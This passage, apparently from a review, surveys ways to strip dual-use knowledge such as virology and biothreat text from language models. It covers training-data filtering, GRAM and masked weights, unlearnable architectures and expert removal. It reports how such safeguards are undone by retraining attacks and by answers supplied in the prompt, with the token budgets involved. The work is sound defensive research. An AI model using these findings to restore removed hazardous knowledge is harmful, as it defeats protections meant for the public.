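Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. In GRAM, the share of topic text that reaches the ordinary weights controls the trade-off between performing well on general stories and removing the topics. Raising that share from none to all increased the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also increased the score on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

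The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects. GRAM and LoRA both removed subjects nearly as well as filtering did, and resisted retraining about as well. Retraining undid most of MaxEnt's removal. GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules active, whereas using four LoRA adapters together made every score worse.

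GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a model with 400 million weights, the researchers hid half of the labels. The removed subjects then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, though GRAM scored slightly lower on general text (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering). Real labelling mistakes may be harder to handle, because they are likely to cluster in the kinds of text that are difficult to classify. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question in a blog post about the work.

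GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The gap is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, so a larger model is still better at a removed subject than a smaller one in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-weight model did suspiciously well on virology when it kept the virology module, and Roland and colleagues attribute this to their training settings.

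Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That is roughly a fifth of what the smallest model was originally trained on for each subject, and about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on.

Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it doesn't use GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

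### Leaving the data out altogether

The most thorough test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. To filter the text, they first searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest, using less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

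For the main training phase, the researchers removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. In the final phase, for one version of the model, they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed, which lowered the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the methods applied to finished models withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of those methods. The researchers also excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the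 full set of WMDP biology questions.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but the defence failed when attackers combined the abstract with further training. Shilov and colleagues expect a model with masked and deleted weights to have the same weakness.

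How long the effect of filtering lasts depends heavily on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with one billion weights. Training the model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was then enough to make it predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood training on thousands of times more tokens. The models and filters differed, but the choice of test probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style, but it needs to know the fact to answer a question about a virus.

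Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by adding suppression to the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting medical text. Undoing both the filter and the suppression took 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model instead raised the number of tokens needed to only about 150,000.

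### Choosing between filtering and marked weights

Filtering is the simpler choice for a single public model and a subject that is easy to recognise. It costs little, works with any architecture and has the best evidence that its effect lasts. It also produces no dangerous version of the model that someone could steal. A developer who uses marked weights does produce one, and has to guard or destroy it.

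Marked weights make more sense than filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. GRAM trains all the versions with the compute of one ordinary run, whereas filtering takes more training compute with every added version. However, GRAM increases the number of active feed-forward weights by up to 10%, and Roland and colleagues warn that putting it into a production system would take considerable work.

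Both approaches need labels, and both are affected by labeling mistakes. If the classifier misses text on the topic, a filtered model trains on it as usual, while Selective Gradient Masking can still confine part of what the model learns from it to the marked weights. Harmless text that the classifier flags by mistake is largely wasted under both methods, because filtering drops it and Selective Gradient Masking uses it to train weights that the developer will delete. Such false alarms are common. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

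The evidence for marked weights also comes from smaller models and narrower tests. The largest model tested had 254 million weights for Selective Gradient Masking and 5 billion for GRAM, and both studies measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. Roland and colleagues don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, or whether such training would spread the knowledge beyond its module.

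### Removing a subject nobody planned for

If a developer discovers after training that some knowledge is dangerous, GRAM can't remove it, because the model has no module for it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) make every source removable. They trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and an article's title determines which 100 neurons in the pool are active when the model trains on that article. Details found only in that article tend to be stored in those 100 neurons, while knowledge that many articles repeat tends to be stored in the shared ones.

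To make the model forget an article, the developer stops the model from using that article's combination of neurons. This suits a company that keeps its weights private. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to zero the neurons, which other articles also use. Since each article uses a random 1.25% of the pool, removing about 55 articles this way would zero half the pool.

Another approach adds the removable part after training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start with a finished mixture-of-experts model and copy the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. They train the copies only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text. They then delete the copies and apply RMU lightly to remove leftover hazardous knowledge. This lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on WMDP biology from 83.2% to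 32.4%.

After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score had risen only to 42.8%. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in the method that removes experts, the developer puts them back for the further training and deletes them again at the end, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads the public version has to train it without those experts and might restore the knowledge faster.

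None of these designs can remove what a model can work out from the rest of its training. When Ghosal and colleagues compared their model with one retrained without the chosen articles, the retrained model still got some facts right that had appeared in only one of those articles, because it could infer them from general knowledge or a similar article. The problem is larger for dangerous subjects. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help build a biological weapon, and that filtering the training data broadly enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology. They hope marked weights will allow a finer separation between dangerous and useful abilities, but accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge.
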